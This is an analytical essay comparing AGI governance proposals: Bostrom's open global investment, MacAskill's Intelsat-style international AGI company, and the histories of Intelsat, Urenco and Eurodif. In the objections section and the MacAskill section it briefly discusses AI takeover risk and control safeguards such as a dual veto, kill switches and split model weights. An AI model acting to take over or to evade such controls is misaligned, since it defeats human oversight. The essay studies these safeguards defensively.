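Bostrom also considers the argument that shares hardly matter, because AGI could create so much wealth that a tiny fraction would satisfy anyone. Someone who owned ten solar systems would have few material needs that a thousand galaxies would meet better. He replies that this future may seem too unreal to reassure governments during the race, whereas they can see their shares rise in value. He adds that many people care about their position relative to others. But this concern with relative position is also a difficulty for OGI, because owning part of the winner does not put a state ahead of the winner.

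### When a stake could tip the balance

Bostrom describes two situations in which a rival might give up its own project. In one, it is overwhelmingly clear that racing carries an extremely high risk of existential catastrophe, so even a great power might slow down and rely on the shared project. In the other, an American company is so far ahead that competing is obviously futile and would only reduce the time available to make AGI safe.

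Bostrom gives no figures, but a simple calculation shows how much work the stake does in each situation. Suppose a state cares only about money and gets nothing after a catastrophe. It owns a fraction S of AGI Corp and keeps it whatever it does. If it races, it wins with probability q. Let p₁ be the probability that AGI is safe if the state steps back, and p₂ the probability if it races. As fractions of the prize, its expected payoffs are

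stepping back: Sp₁

racing: p₂(q + (1 − q)S).

The second expression includes (1 − q)S because a state that races and loses still collects its dividends. It does better by stepping back only if

p₂/p₁ < S/(q + (1 − q)S).

With a 20% stake and an even chance of winning, the right-hand side is one third. Racing would have to cut the chance of safe AGI from, say, 90% to below 30% before the state preferred to stop. With a 5% stake, the chance would have to fall below 9%, and with no stake the state would never stop. The shares therefore give the state some reason to stop when the danger is extreme.

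Shares do less to stop a rival that is merely far behind. If racing adds no danger, p₂/p₁ is 1 and the condition fails however small q is. The state then stops only if its project costs more than it adds to the state's expected winnings. Supposing AGI is certain to be safe, a project with a 10% chance of winning adds 10% of the prize if the state has no stake and 8% if it has a 20% stake.

If racing meant losing its shares, a state would instead step back when p₂/p₁ was below S/q. The table compares the two arrangements for a 20% stake.

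| Rival's chance of winning if it races | Fall in the chance of safe AGI that makes it stop, if it keeps its shares | Fall that makes it stop, if racing costs it its shares |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | more than 67% | more than 60% |
| 25% | more than 50% | more than 20% |
| 10% | more than 29% | none needed |

This suggests that a promise not to compete would strengthen OGI considerably, as it seems to have strengthened Microsoft's first agreement with OpenAI. Bostrom's plan comes closest to requiring such a promise when it restricts Class B and Class C shares to countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, but he does not say that the framework would forbid independent projects. He also suggests that the United States could offer Class C shares to countries that join it in restricting chip exports. A rule that took shares away from a country for starting an independent project would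 be hard to reconcile with the promise never to expropriate investors, unless buyers had agreed to it in advance.

The calculation leaves out military position, which would make a state more reluctant to stop, and the value the state places on its citizens' lives, which would make it less reluctant.

### Compared with a national project or a CERN for AGI

Much of the case for OGI rests on the weaknesses of the alternatives. One is a "Manhattan Project for AGI", run by the US government like the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Another is a "CERN for AGI", which many governments would own and operate together, as they do the European particle physics laboratory. *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), a summary for the website AISafety.info, rates the models using Bostrom's opinions where he gives them and the website's own judgment elsewhere. The table gives some of the ratings,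 which are the same for OGI-1 and OGI-N.

| | OGI | Manhattan Project | CERN for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shares in benefits and control | Investors and host government | Host government | All governments |
| Massive government funding | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time to set up | Months | Years | Years |
| Difficulty of keeping secrets | Medium | Low | High |
| Effect on international conflict | Reduces it | Increases it | Reduces it |
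| Discouragement to other projects | Medium | High | High |

The last row seems to conflict with Bostrom's claim that a Manhattan Project would give foreign powers more reason to start their own. Algon may have meant private companies in the same country, which a national project could deprive of chips and staff.

Bostrom's comparison with a Manhattan Project is plausible financially, since foreigners could not buy a share of such a project and so would get no dividends or votes. The difference in security is smaller than it looks, at least for OGI-1. Bostrom expects that ordinary regulation could not keep up with very fast progress, and that effective oversight might require an unusually close link between AGI Corp and the government, perhaps with officials working inside the company or even a public-private partnership. A rival's defence ministry might see little difference between this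 and a national project. The United States would also collect most of the tax on AGI Corp's profits before foreign shareholders received anything.

OGI has a less clear advantage over a CERN for AGI. Bostrom accepts that a CERN for AGI might be fairer and more acceptable to the great powers, but doubts that it could develop AGI as quickly as a company or keep its work secret with staff from all over the world. National and commercial projects would also continue unless every capable country signed a binding agreement to close them. If countries would sign one, he argues, they might be equally willing to close their projects in favour of an American company whose shares they could buy.

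But Bostrom admits that they might not be. He can imagine China shutting down its own efforts for a project run jointly by governments but refusing to do so for an American corporation, even if it had an equal investment in the corporation. Joint ownership by governments might then remove more independent projects than OGI could. Bostrom replies that such an agreement seems remote for now, while companies and investors could start moving towards OGI immediately.

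### Objections and replies

LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, republished *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* in August 2025, and Bostrom answered many of the comments. One reader argued that the plan was hopeless because President Trump had ensured that the US government "cannot credibly guarantee anything at all". Bostrom called this an overstatement, because international investors were still buying American assets and yields on 30-year US government bonds, which rise when lenders lose confidence, were not high by historical standards. He added that if people trusted American property law more than other American promises, that would be a reason to prefer OGI to a treaty. The reader replied that investors could buy American assets without any faith in the country's government.

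Bond yields are weak evidence of whether a government would let a military rival own a fifth of its most important company, because a government can reliably pay its lenders and still refuse to allow this.

Another reader asked how OGI would work in China, where property rights are weaker. Bostrom answered that a Chinese company would count as OGI only if foreign investors had reasonably reliable assurances, so weak property rights make a Chinese version less likely but not less desirable. If only American shares are safe to own, Chinese investors can hold stakes in American companies but not the reverse, and in the models one-way stakes were less effective at reducing competition than mutual ones.

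Wei Dai, who had declined to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, objected that OGI would reward founders and early investors for increasing the risk of extinction. Bostrom replied that they had acted under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. Higher taxes would be compatible with OGI, such as an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, as long as rates did not approach 100%. However, the objection also applies to people who have not yet founded a company, because promising to protect enormous fortunes from seizure and punitive taxes makes winning more attractive to them, while a prize share is meant to make it less attractive.

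Shareholders may also want the developer to go faster. A commenter in the same discussion warned that investing in a leading laboratory creates a moral hazard, because the investor would lose money by supporting regulation that lowers the laboratory's value. The warning was about individuals, but it applies equally to a government with $400 billion in AGI Corp, which would lose money if the company paused. Bostrom's example allows for new share offerings as well as purchases of existing shares. Another reader suggested that governments buy only existing shares from other investors, so that their money would not speed up development. This would help, although heavy demand for existing shares could still raise the price at which a company sells new ones.

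Several readers asked how OGI would stop an AI from taking over the world. Bostrom replied that OGI did not particularly address this danger, which he considered common to all the governance models, but that the dual veto gave two chances to stop an unsafe system, compared with one under a Manhattan Project. A member of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, disagreed, saying that the team's proposed plan to halt development before superintelligence would address the danger directly. Another reader defended OGI-1, arguing that a company without close competitors could take its time.

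Bostrom conceded that OGI was presumably the wrong plan for anyone who wanted to stop AGI completely. He thought AI was more likely to be aligned than shut down.

### Would investors become less hostile?

Bostrom also argues that politicians and business leaders with money in AGI Corp would have personal reasons to oppose its seizure and other hostile acts against it. An experiment in Israel offers some evidence on whether owning shares makes people more conciliatory.

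In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) report an experiment with 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before Israel's March 2015 election. They randomly assigned 309 to a control group and offered the other 1,036 financial assets worth $50 or $100. Of these, 414 were assigned Israeli stocks or a stock index, 416 were assigned Palestinian equivalents, and 206 got vouchers, nearly all for buying an Israeli index fund. For up to seven weeks, participants could trade a tenth of their holdings each week, and they lost that tenth if they didn't enter a decision. Jha and Shayo asked about politics in separate surveys. Only one participant mentioned the election when asked what researchers could learn from the investment study.

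In the control group, 24.8% voted for left-wing parties, which supported restarting peace talks with the Palestinians, and 35.8% voted for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of them. Among those offered assets, the left got 30.9% and the right 31.2%. After adjusting for past votes and personal characteristics, Jha and Shayo estimated that the offer raised the left's share by 5.9 percentage points and lowered the right's by 4.4, although the second estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066). Because they had recruited extra swing voters, they also reweighted the sample to match the electorate, which changed the estimates to a 4.3-point gain for the left and a 5.1-point loss for the right.

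Participants offered assets also became more willing to accept specific concessions, such as dividing Jerusalem. In a survey of 943 of the original participants a year later, those who had been offered assets were still 4.9 points more likely to favour the left, but their greater support for concessions was no longer statistically significant.

These effects are large for such small sums, but they do not seem to come from the investors' financial interest. Jha and Shayo cashed out a third of the investors just before the election, and those people changed their votes at least as much as the ones who still had money at stake. An endowment of $50 worked almost as well as one of $100. The investors came to expect more economic benefit for Israel from a peace agreement, while their expectations for their own finances did not change. They seem to have learned something about the economic costs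 of conflict by trading. Bostrom's argument depends on a personal stake, and Jha and Shayo note that their results do not rule out an effect of financial self-interest when holdings are larger.

It also made little difference whose companies people owned, since Palestinian assets raised support for concessions by almost exactly as much as the others. People assigned Palestinian stocks were slightly less likely to accept them and followed them less closely afterwards, but Israeli stocks also performed better during the study, which makes them hard to compare. If the same applied to AGI, giving Chinese investors shares in Chinese companies might make them as conciliatory as giving them shares in AGI Corp.

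The participants were also ordinary voters, and the leaders of a national AGI project may be harder to influence. The estimated effect on votes was zero among Jewish settlers in the West Bank and in the Jerusalem region, and weak among religious voters, although their attitudes to concessions did change.

A bigger difference is that peace tends to raise the price of both Israeli and Palestinian stocks, whereas an AGI developer could benefit from a race. The race may bring it subsidies and military contracts, and its shares may rise when a foreign competitor fails. Jha and Shayo avoided companies with obvious ties to national defence, and they expected large stakes in companies that benefit from conflict to weaken the effect.

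Jha (2015), in *Financial Asset Holdings and Political Attitudes*, used 1,842 biographies to study members of Parliament around the English Civil War of the 1640s. According to Jha's *Shares, Coalition Formation and Political Development*, owning shares was a major determinant of members' support for political reform. The shares gave people with different interests a common stake in overseas ventures, where the king had broad discretion.

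This supports Bostrom's expectation that investors will unite against a ruler who threatens their assets, but it is hardly an example of reduced hostility. Stanford Graduate School of Business titled its article about the research *How Financial Innovation Helped Start the English Civil War*. Shareholders in AGI Corp might likewise join forces to stop an American president from seizing it. But neither the Israeli voters nor the English members of Parliament provide much evidence that Chinese shareholders would also press Beijing to slow its own project.

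## Intelsat and the plan for an AGI company modelled on it

A government that bought shares under OGI could keep its own AGI project. If governments instead own a company by treaty, the treaty can include a promise not to compete, as it would in Will MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI". MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, took the name and much of the voting system from Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat's owners also made promises about separate satellite systems, and many later launched their own satellites.

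### A company owned by its customers

In 1962 the US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with some government-appointed directors, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. The United States was well ahead in the technology and could have built a system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) attributes the decision to share largely to the Cold War. The US government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to stop AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, from building a monopoly network that would serve only rich countries.

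In August 1964, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first went up in April 1965, and by July 1969 the network covered the world. It carried the moon landing to 500 million viewers, according to *Telecommunications* (1996), a report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress.

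Each country named one organisation, usually its state telephone company, to invest in Intelsat. COMSAT invested for the United States. Permanent terms took effect in 1973 under the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), which set each investor's share equal to its percentage of all use of the satellites. A country that accounted for 10% of the traffic had to supply 10% of the capital, owned 10% of Intelsat and had roughly 10% of the votes. If it moved half of its traffic to its own satellites, Intelsat's total traffic would fall by 5% and the country's share would drop to 5/95, or about 5.3%.

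That country would lose votes and future returns, but it would also get capital back and owe less later. Intelsat therefore worked much like a cooperative, in which members own the business in proportion to what they buy from it. Its shares never entitled members to a fixed part of what the winner of a race earned, and giving some of them up was a fairly small penalty for building a separate system.

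### How American control declined

Votes followed use under the interim agreements too, and the members first estimated use from international telephone traffic. The United States started with about 60% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, however many countries joined. It could block any decision, but it needed another 12.5% of the votes to pass fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European support. For a few of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans couldn't block them permanently. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

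Forethought describes the promise of a later renegotiation as the concession the United States made to get these terms. Everyone expected its technological lead, and so its bargaining power, to shrink. Under the 1971 agreement, no board member could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the others divided any excess equally. A substantive decision needed either two thirds of the votes, from at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40%, the United States could keep a proposal from reaching two thirds, but on a board of 20 any 17 members could still pass it. GAO reported that COMSAT's investment share had fallen to 19% by 1996, although it was still the largest.

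The United States kept considerable power over Intelsat that did not depend on its votes. By the 1990s, private satellite companies were complaining that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax. Intelsat's decision-makers thought its intergovernmental structure made it too slow to compete, and in 1999 it announced that it would privatise. Congress set conditions for the privatisation in the ORBIT Act of 2000. According to a U.S. Senate report on the legislation, Intelsat would have no direct access to the American market, the most lucrative in the world, until it had privatised.

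In July 2001 Intelsat, which by then had 148 member countries, transferred its satellites and financial assets to a private company. Three years later the company's board approved its sale to four private investors, which would end the original investors' ownership, according to GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004).

### What the owners promised about separate systems

The interim agreements ruled out regional satellite systems. In 1971, the United States wanted to keep that rule but settled for a procedure that members had to follow before setting up their own systems. A member's obligations to Intelsat depended on the system's purpose.

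| Purpose of the separate system | What the member had to do first | What Intelsat could give an opinion on |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone, television and similar public services at home | Consult the board | Technical interference |
| The same services between countries | Provide all relevant information and consult the assembly of member states | Technical interference, significant economic harm to Intelsat, and whether members would keep their direct links through it |
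| Specialised services, such as weather or navigation | Provide all relevant information to the assembly | Technical interference |
| National security only | Nothing | Nothing |

Intelsat had six months to respond, and its findings were only recommendations. The assembly could expel a member that broke its obligations, but a member that consulted Intelsat and then ignored an unfavourable finding had still met its duty to consult.

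The exemption for national security did little harm to Intelsat, because armed forces already had separate satellites and most of the market was commercial. The same exemption in an AGI treaty would do far more harm, because a state could describe almost any AGI project as a security project.

### Whether part-owners stopped building their own

The Soviet Union did not join while Intelsat had its near-monopoly. In 1971 it set up a rival, Intersputnik, whose *Establishment Agreement* describes it as an open international organisation of governments. Intersputnik remained small, but this is weak evidence that Intelsat discouraged competition, because the Soviet Union was behind in the technology, most of its long-distance traffic was domestic, and it had no stake in Intelsat to lose.

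Western Europe is a better test. In the early 1960s, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but concluded that they lacked the technology, so they negotiated for the best terms they could get. France and West Germany, both members of Intelsat, later developed a pair of communications satellites called Symphonie. They had planned to use a European rocket, Europa, but its test flights kept failing and its sponsors cancelled it in 1973. The remaining option was American rockets, and the US government agreed to launch the satellites on condition that the two countries used them for experiments and did not run a commercial service that competed with Intelsat.

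Symphonie went into orbit in 1974 and 1975 on those terms. The episode strengthened the French argument for an independent launcher, and the European rocket Ariane first flew in 1979. In 1983 an Ariane launched a satellite for Eutelsat, a regional system whose European members also owned parts of Intelsat. France and Germany had accepted limits because they needed a rocket, and the limits lasted until about the time Europe had its own.

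Other members did the same. Indonesia, which had signed the 1971 agreement on the day it opened for signature, had its own Palapa satellites by 1976. Arab states set up Arabsat. China joined Intelsat in 1977 and launched its own communications satellite in 1984. By 1996 companies that broadcast within one region could choose among several systems, and GAO noted that many of these belonged to governments or telephone monopolies that were also investors in Intelsat.

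Even Intelsat's largest owner eventually encouraged competition. In December 1983 a company called Orion was seeking permission to run a satellite service across the North Atlantic. John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later Chief Justice, warned in a memo that approval would be "the first breach" in Intelsat's profitable position (Roberts (1983), in *Letter to Craig Fuller Requesting Meeting to Discuss the Orion North Atlantic*). The following year President Reagan allowed American companies to operate international satellites outside Intelsat. To protect Intelsat, regulators at first barred these companies from connecting to public telephone networks. They relaxed the rule as Intelsat repeatedly found that the new systems would do it no significant economic harm.

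Part-ownership did hold back private competitors, because many of Intelsat's investors also licensed satellite services in their own countries and could keep out companies that threatened their investment. Companies told GAO that some countries licensed ground stations only if they served Intelsat's satellites, or charged rivals prohibitive fees. However, owning a stake did not stop investors from building satellites themselves.

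Intelsat still had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, which might be long enough for an AGI company if it built AGI within that time. It is hard to tell how much shared ownership delayed competition. Members had good service and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, so they had less need for alternatives. But for most of that period the interim agreements prohibited regional systems, and the United States controlled the only rockets available to its allies.

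### Who would own Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's plan, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty in plain English. The company would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because the world's chip industry depends on their companies. Any other country could become a non-founding member by buying shares and accepting the rules. Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment, as well as the right to buy advanced chips.

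| Holder | Share of the company | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10%, half divided equally between countries and half by population | Not clearly specified |
| Non-founding members, companies and individuals | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

A country would be in good standing if it could show that it was not training frontier models without permission and had not attacked a member. It would not have to join or pay anything. Besides its free shares, it would get cheap but restricted access to the company's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that lost their good standing would lose all trade in AI and AI-related products.

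Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board of governors. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and 1% of that is $10 billion. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% equally, each would have nearly 1.9% and a seat. But if they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have well under 1% and no seat.

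The company would not train models itself. It would hire one or more developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, much as COMSAT hired satellite makers, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it would be worth it because a project with a long lead could stop and start development as safety required.

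### How a vote would work

The United States could make most decisions alone, since its 52% is a simple majority. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the core idea is that giving other countries real influence over a few decisions secures most of the benefits of an international project. The draft treaty's list of these decisions includes which developer to hire, what limits to place on the models' values and loyalties, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and whether a country is in good standing. Each would need two thirds of the votes. In the main text of the proposal, each would also need the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

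Suppose the United States wants to deploy a new model. Assume that every share carries a vote and that the eight other founders have equal stakes of 1.875%. The United States persuades five of them, which satisfies the rule about founders. But the six countries have only

52 + (5 × 1.875) = 61.4%

of the votes, and they need 66.7%. They must find another 5.3% among the remaining founders and the countries outside.

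Four founders could block the deployment, although together they would own only 7.5% of the company. This is a strong protection, but MacAskill leaves the founders' rule out of the draft treaty. Without that rule, opponents would need more than a third of all votes to block the deployment, which is about 70% of the votes the United States does not hold.

Countries that are not founders would have even less influence. The founders' combined 67% is just over two thirds, so if they all agreed, everyone else together could not stop them. A state that bought all the shares for sale would have 23% of the votes, plus any votes from its free shares, and could not block any decision by itself.

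The plan also does not say which shares count towards the total. Companies may buy shares but cannot vote, and the shares on offer will take years to sell. If only voting shares count, the American percentage is higher.

| Shares that count in a vote | US share of the votes | What the US needs to reach two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52% | Another 14.7 percentage points |
| Founders' shares and the 10% for countries in good standing | 67.5% | Nothing |
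| Founders' shares only | 77.6% | Nothing |

In the last two cases, the United States could make every decision on the draft treaty's list by itself. It would fall below two thirds of the votes only if countries other than the founders held voting shares equal to more than 11% of the company. But if two thirds means two thirds of all shares, including those without a vote, and only the founders can vote, then a founder with as little as 0.4% could block a decision by abstaining. A real treaty would have to specify which shares count, because with the same 52% the United States could either decide alone or need the agreement of nearly all the other founders.

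Together, the allies would have less than half of the votes, so they could block a deployment but not force one. The list of major decisions does not include starting a training run. The company would have to follow a safety policy approved by two thirds of the votes, so the allies' influence over the pace of development would depend on what they got into that policy.

MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States ignores the votes. Half of the company's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Encryption would divide the model weights into pieces, one for each founder, so that any six pieces, but no fewer, could reconstruct them. This would protect a stored copy, but a data centre running the model needs usable weights, and half of the computing power would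 be in the United States. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan, MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches. Under a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

### How much the ban does, and how much the equity

Members would need the company's permission to train any model using more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). They would also have to let inspectors check that the model could not do much to automate AI research. Intelsat's owners made no such promise in their permanent agreement.

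Nearly all of the plan's reduction in racing among the American companies would come from the ban. These companies are the main racers inside the founding group, and the plan gives them contracts but no guaranteed share of the profits. The ban would require them to stop competing to train the largest models even if the plan had no shares. If members instead kept their shares but were free to train frontier models, their position would resemble that of investors under OGI or Intelsat's owners after 1973, and many of those owners built their own systems.

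Gan's model supports this division, since a rule that slowed every laboratory equally reduced the risk of catastrophe far more than sharing half of the prize did. A single project with no close competitor could likewise choose its speed. MacAskill also attributes most of the gains to a monopoly on developing AGI, which the ban creates, and to limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship.

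The shares matter mainly because allies would have little reason to accept the ban without them. Those allies' companies make the machines and memory that advanced chips require, so with their help the AGI company could deny those chips to countries that refused to comply. Without the allies, the United States could restrain its own developers by law but would have less control over anyone else's. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would not be a founder, so the AGI company's control over the chip supply would depend on a country with no special vote. MacAskill suggests that Taiwan might get shares at a discount in return for its factories.

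The effect of the shares on a powerful country outside the founding group depends on how many it has. China has about 17% of the world's population, so its free shares would come to about 0.9% of the company if every country were in good standing. The table applies the calculation from the previous section to a state that cares only about money, has a 25% chance of winning if it races, and loses its shares by racing. The calculation leaves out the price of the shares.

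| China's stake | Fall in the chance of safe AGI that makes it stop |
|---|---|
| Free shares only (0.9%) | more than 96% |
| Free shares and another 10% | more than 56% |
| Free shares and all 23% on sale | more than 4% |

The free shares alone would give China almost no reason to stop. A very large purchase could change that, but only if other countries and companies left most of the shares to China and China valued the money as much as its strategic position. For a country with only free shares, the main reason to stop would be the threat of losing access to chips and AI trade.

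The ban would be harder to enforce if training became much more efficient. MacAskill takes seriously the possibility that AI research could make it 100,000 times more efficient within a year. A run of 10²² operations could then produce what had previously taken 10²⁷, and a secret project would need far fewer chips to break the rule. The company could lower the threshold, but inspectors would then have to watch many more computers. A companion note in the series proposes banning only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research, and encouraging helpful ones such as forecasting. It suggests this could reduce the incentive to race and make the plan more acceptable to industry, although MacAskill is unsure whether developers can separate the abilities in practice.

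Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would avoid a formal ban. Chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership, which would pass them on once it had trained its next model. Other developers could use older chips or build on the partnership's models, but would find it hard to keep up. Belfield thinks allies are unlikely to get formal votes. The US government would consult them and then decide, and they would have influence because they could withdraw money, talent and equipment. The closest precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries get different levels of access depending on what they contribute. Belfield would exclude China entirely because of the espionage risk, and would try to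 reassure it with inspections and edited safety reports.

### China's place in the plan

MacAskill would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would refuse. He leaves Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make Chinese membership more likely. Intelsat's history gives some support for this, since China joined soon after Taiwan left. But Intelsat offered telephone and television links, and China did not have to give up its own satellites to join.

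To join Intelsat for AGI, China would have to stop its most advanced AI training outside a company that the United States largely controls. It could not block the deployment of a system it regarded as a threat, and it would hold neither a kill switch nor part of the weights. Its protection would be the members' promise not to use AI against China's sovereignty. If China expected the United States to break that promise, it would have little reason to join, whatever the dividends.

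If China stayed out, the plan could still end the race among American companies and give them more time. It could also make the race with China more hostile, because nine rich countries would be pooling their money and chips against China and cutting off its AI trade. MacAskill acknowledges that his plan is less likely to include China than a project led by the United Nations, and that China's absence could lead to racing or conflict. He prefers his plan because he considers it more feasible and because it concedes less to authoritarian governments.

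### MacAskill's doubts

MacAskill describes the plan as unfinished research that he does not expect to continue, and calls its details "almost certainly off-base". He still tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible option. He mainly worries that it would be an unusual form of government, that bureaucracy could lead to bad decisions, and that it could concentrate more power than well-regulated private development would.

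It is also uncertain whether the United States would agree. In the 1960s it wanted partners for the sake of its reputation, and it decided to share satellites before consulting anyone. For AGI, the incentives MacAskill proposes are help with costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. He also suggests that allies could apply pressure by withholding equipment or threatening to build their own "Airbus for AGI". He thinks governments would accept such large commitments more readily if they believed AI was about to improve itself extremely quickly, but he thinks it more likely that American leaders will see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet.

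A reader of a forum post presenting *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* raised the more basic objection that several governments might be unable to keep the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. MacAskill's answer is very strict security and divided weights. But each additional founding government gives spies another target, and a stolen model could give an outside project the head start that the ban was meant to prevent.

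In the footnotes to Forethought's newsletter version, MacAskill writes that he has become more hesitant about an international project since he first drafted the plan. He now thinks it is more likely that any explosion in AI progress driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that companies would solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. If he is right about both, a monopoly that can slow down at the critical moment would be less useful, but concentrating so much power in one company would still be dangerous.

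## Eurodif and Urenco: shared uranium enrichment in place of national plants

Uranium enrichment was a harder test of shared ownership than Intelsat. Few governments felt threatened when a neighbour launched a communications satellite, but the machines that enrich uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs. Enrichment is also expensive. In the early 1970s, two groups of countries set up companies, Urenco and Eurodif, to enrich uranium together instead of each building its own plant. Urenco still operates, backed by the same three countries. Iran invested in Eurodif but never received any fuel from it.

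Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of it, most power stations need about 3.5%, and weapons usually need about 93%. But enriching uranium to 3.5% takes six tenths of the work needed to make it weapons-grade, according to *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an expert group's report for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The report estimated that a country with a working plant might need only a few months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A few shared plants would therefore be safer than many national ones, as well as cheaper.

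### A veto for each government

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were each developing the gas centrifuge, a cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move towards the wall. Each could have enriched uranium for its own power stations, but not at a competitive cost. In March 1970 they signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to develop the technology together and sell enriched uranium commercially.

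The treaty, published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office as *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), entitles each country to an equal interest in the business. It creates a Joint Committee on which each government has one vote and decisions must be unanimous. The committee decides on exports of centrifuges, transfers of technology to other countries, the sites of major plants and changes in ownership. It does not run the business, which has its own board.

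The German government has a veto over Urenco's technology without owning any of the company. The British and Dutch governments each own a third, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, own the rest, according to Urenco's web page *Governance*. In 2013 the Dutch government agreed to sell its shares under certain conditions, but the Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted that any sale would need the consent of all three governments. The Dutch government still owns its third.

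### What the partners gave up

The treaty bars the three governments from commercial centrifuge enrichment outside the partnership. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint companies, and may go ahead alone only if they have not accepted within four months. Even then, it must offer them the results. Since 1981, any of the three has been able to leave on a year's notice, but its promises about secrecy, inspections and weapons would stay in force until the parties agreed on replacements.

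The partners were slow to pool their efforts. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE, they agreed that each would build its own pilot plant. Each had already invested heavily in its own designs, and in 1974 they gave up on developing a single centrifuge and let each country continue with its own. They had planned to split the cost of every plant equally, but by the mid-1970s the host country was paying two thirds, and later 90%. For a time, Urenco was close to being three national companies with small stakes in one another's plants. The partners did not reorganise it as a single international business until 1993, with plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and research in Germany.

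That division of labour gives the partners a practical reason to stay. A country that left could keep running the plant on its territory, but the IAEA experts thought it would struggle to make new centrifuges or restart its own research. The members of an AGI company could copy this by each taking on work that the others could not easily replace, although Urenco took more than twenty years to divide its work this way.

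The treaty's ban does not cover military projects. In June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help produce fuel for defence reactors. Britain's nuclear submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and Britain has depended on the United States for it since the 1960s. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) argues that Britain's most practical option is a separate military plant, and that the treaty gives Britain's partners no legal power to stop one. They could still refuse to supply the centrifuges, which come from a company owned jointly by Urenco and the French firm Orano. But the Dutch foreign minister has told parliament that Urenco must cooperate.

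Britain already has nuclear weapons, so its partners have little reason to object. A gap like this one, or like Intelsat's exemption for national security, would matter far more in an AGI treaty.

### The designs that leaked

In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch contractor, stole centrifuge designs from Urenco. He became known as the father of Pakistan's bomb. According to the Washington Institute, a think tank, he later supplied the designs to Iran and Libya.

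The Almelo treaty already contained common secrecy rules, and nobody could lawfully transfer the technology abroad without the approval of all three governments. These rules controlled what the governments did with the technology, but the governments also had to trust contractors and employees whom they had not all chosen. The IAEA experts listed wider access to know-how as a drawback of joint plants, but they thought that staff from several countries would make it harder for a host government to divert material or seize a plant.

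The theft helped three more countries pursue enrichment, and at least two of them, Pakistan and Iran, built plants. This is a major drawback to weigh against the benefit of combining three national programmes into one. A purely Dutch programme might also have leaked, since it too would have used contractors. But a shared project usually gives more organisations access to secrets, which is also a weakness of MacAskill's plan.

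### Iran's tenth of Eurodif

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany also joined early talks about Eurodif, a French-led project, but withdrew because they preferred the centrifuge. France had mastered an older method, gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous membranes. It founded Eurodif in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Sweden soon left and Iran joined. The disagreement over technology left Europe with two competing consortia instead of one.

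The French senator Genton (1980), in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, described how Eurodif worked. It built a single plant, at Tricastin in southern France, and France kept the technology to itself. French companies received three quarters of the construction orders. Each owner could take a fraction of the enriched uranium equal to its share of the capital.

| Owner | Share of Eurodif in 1980 |
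|---|---|
| Cogema, a French state company | 36.53% |
| Sofidif, a joint company of Cogema and Iran | 25% |
| Italy | 16.25% |
| Belgium | 11.11% |
| Spain | 11.11% |

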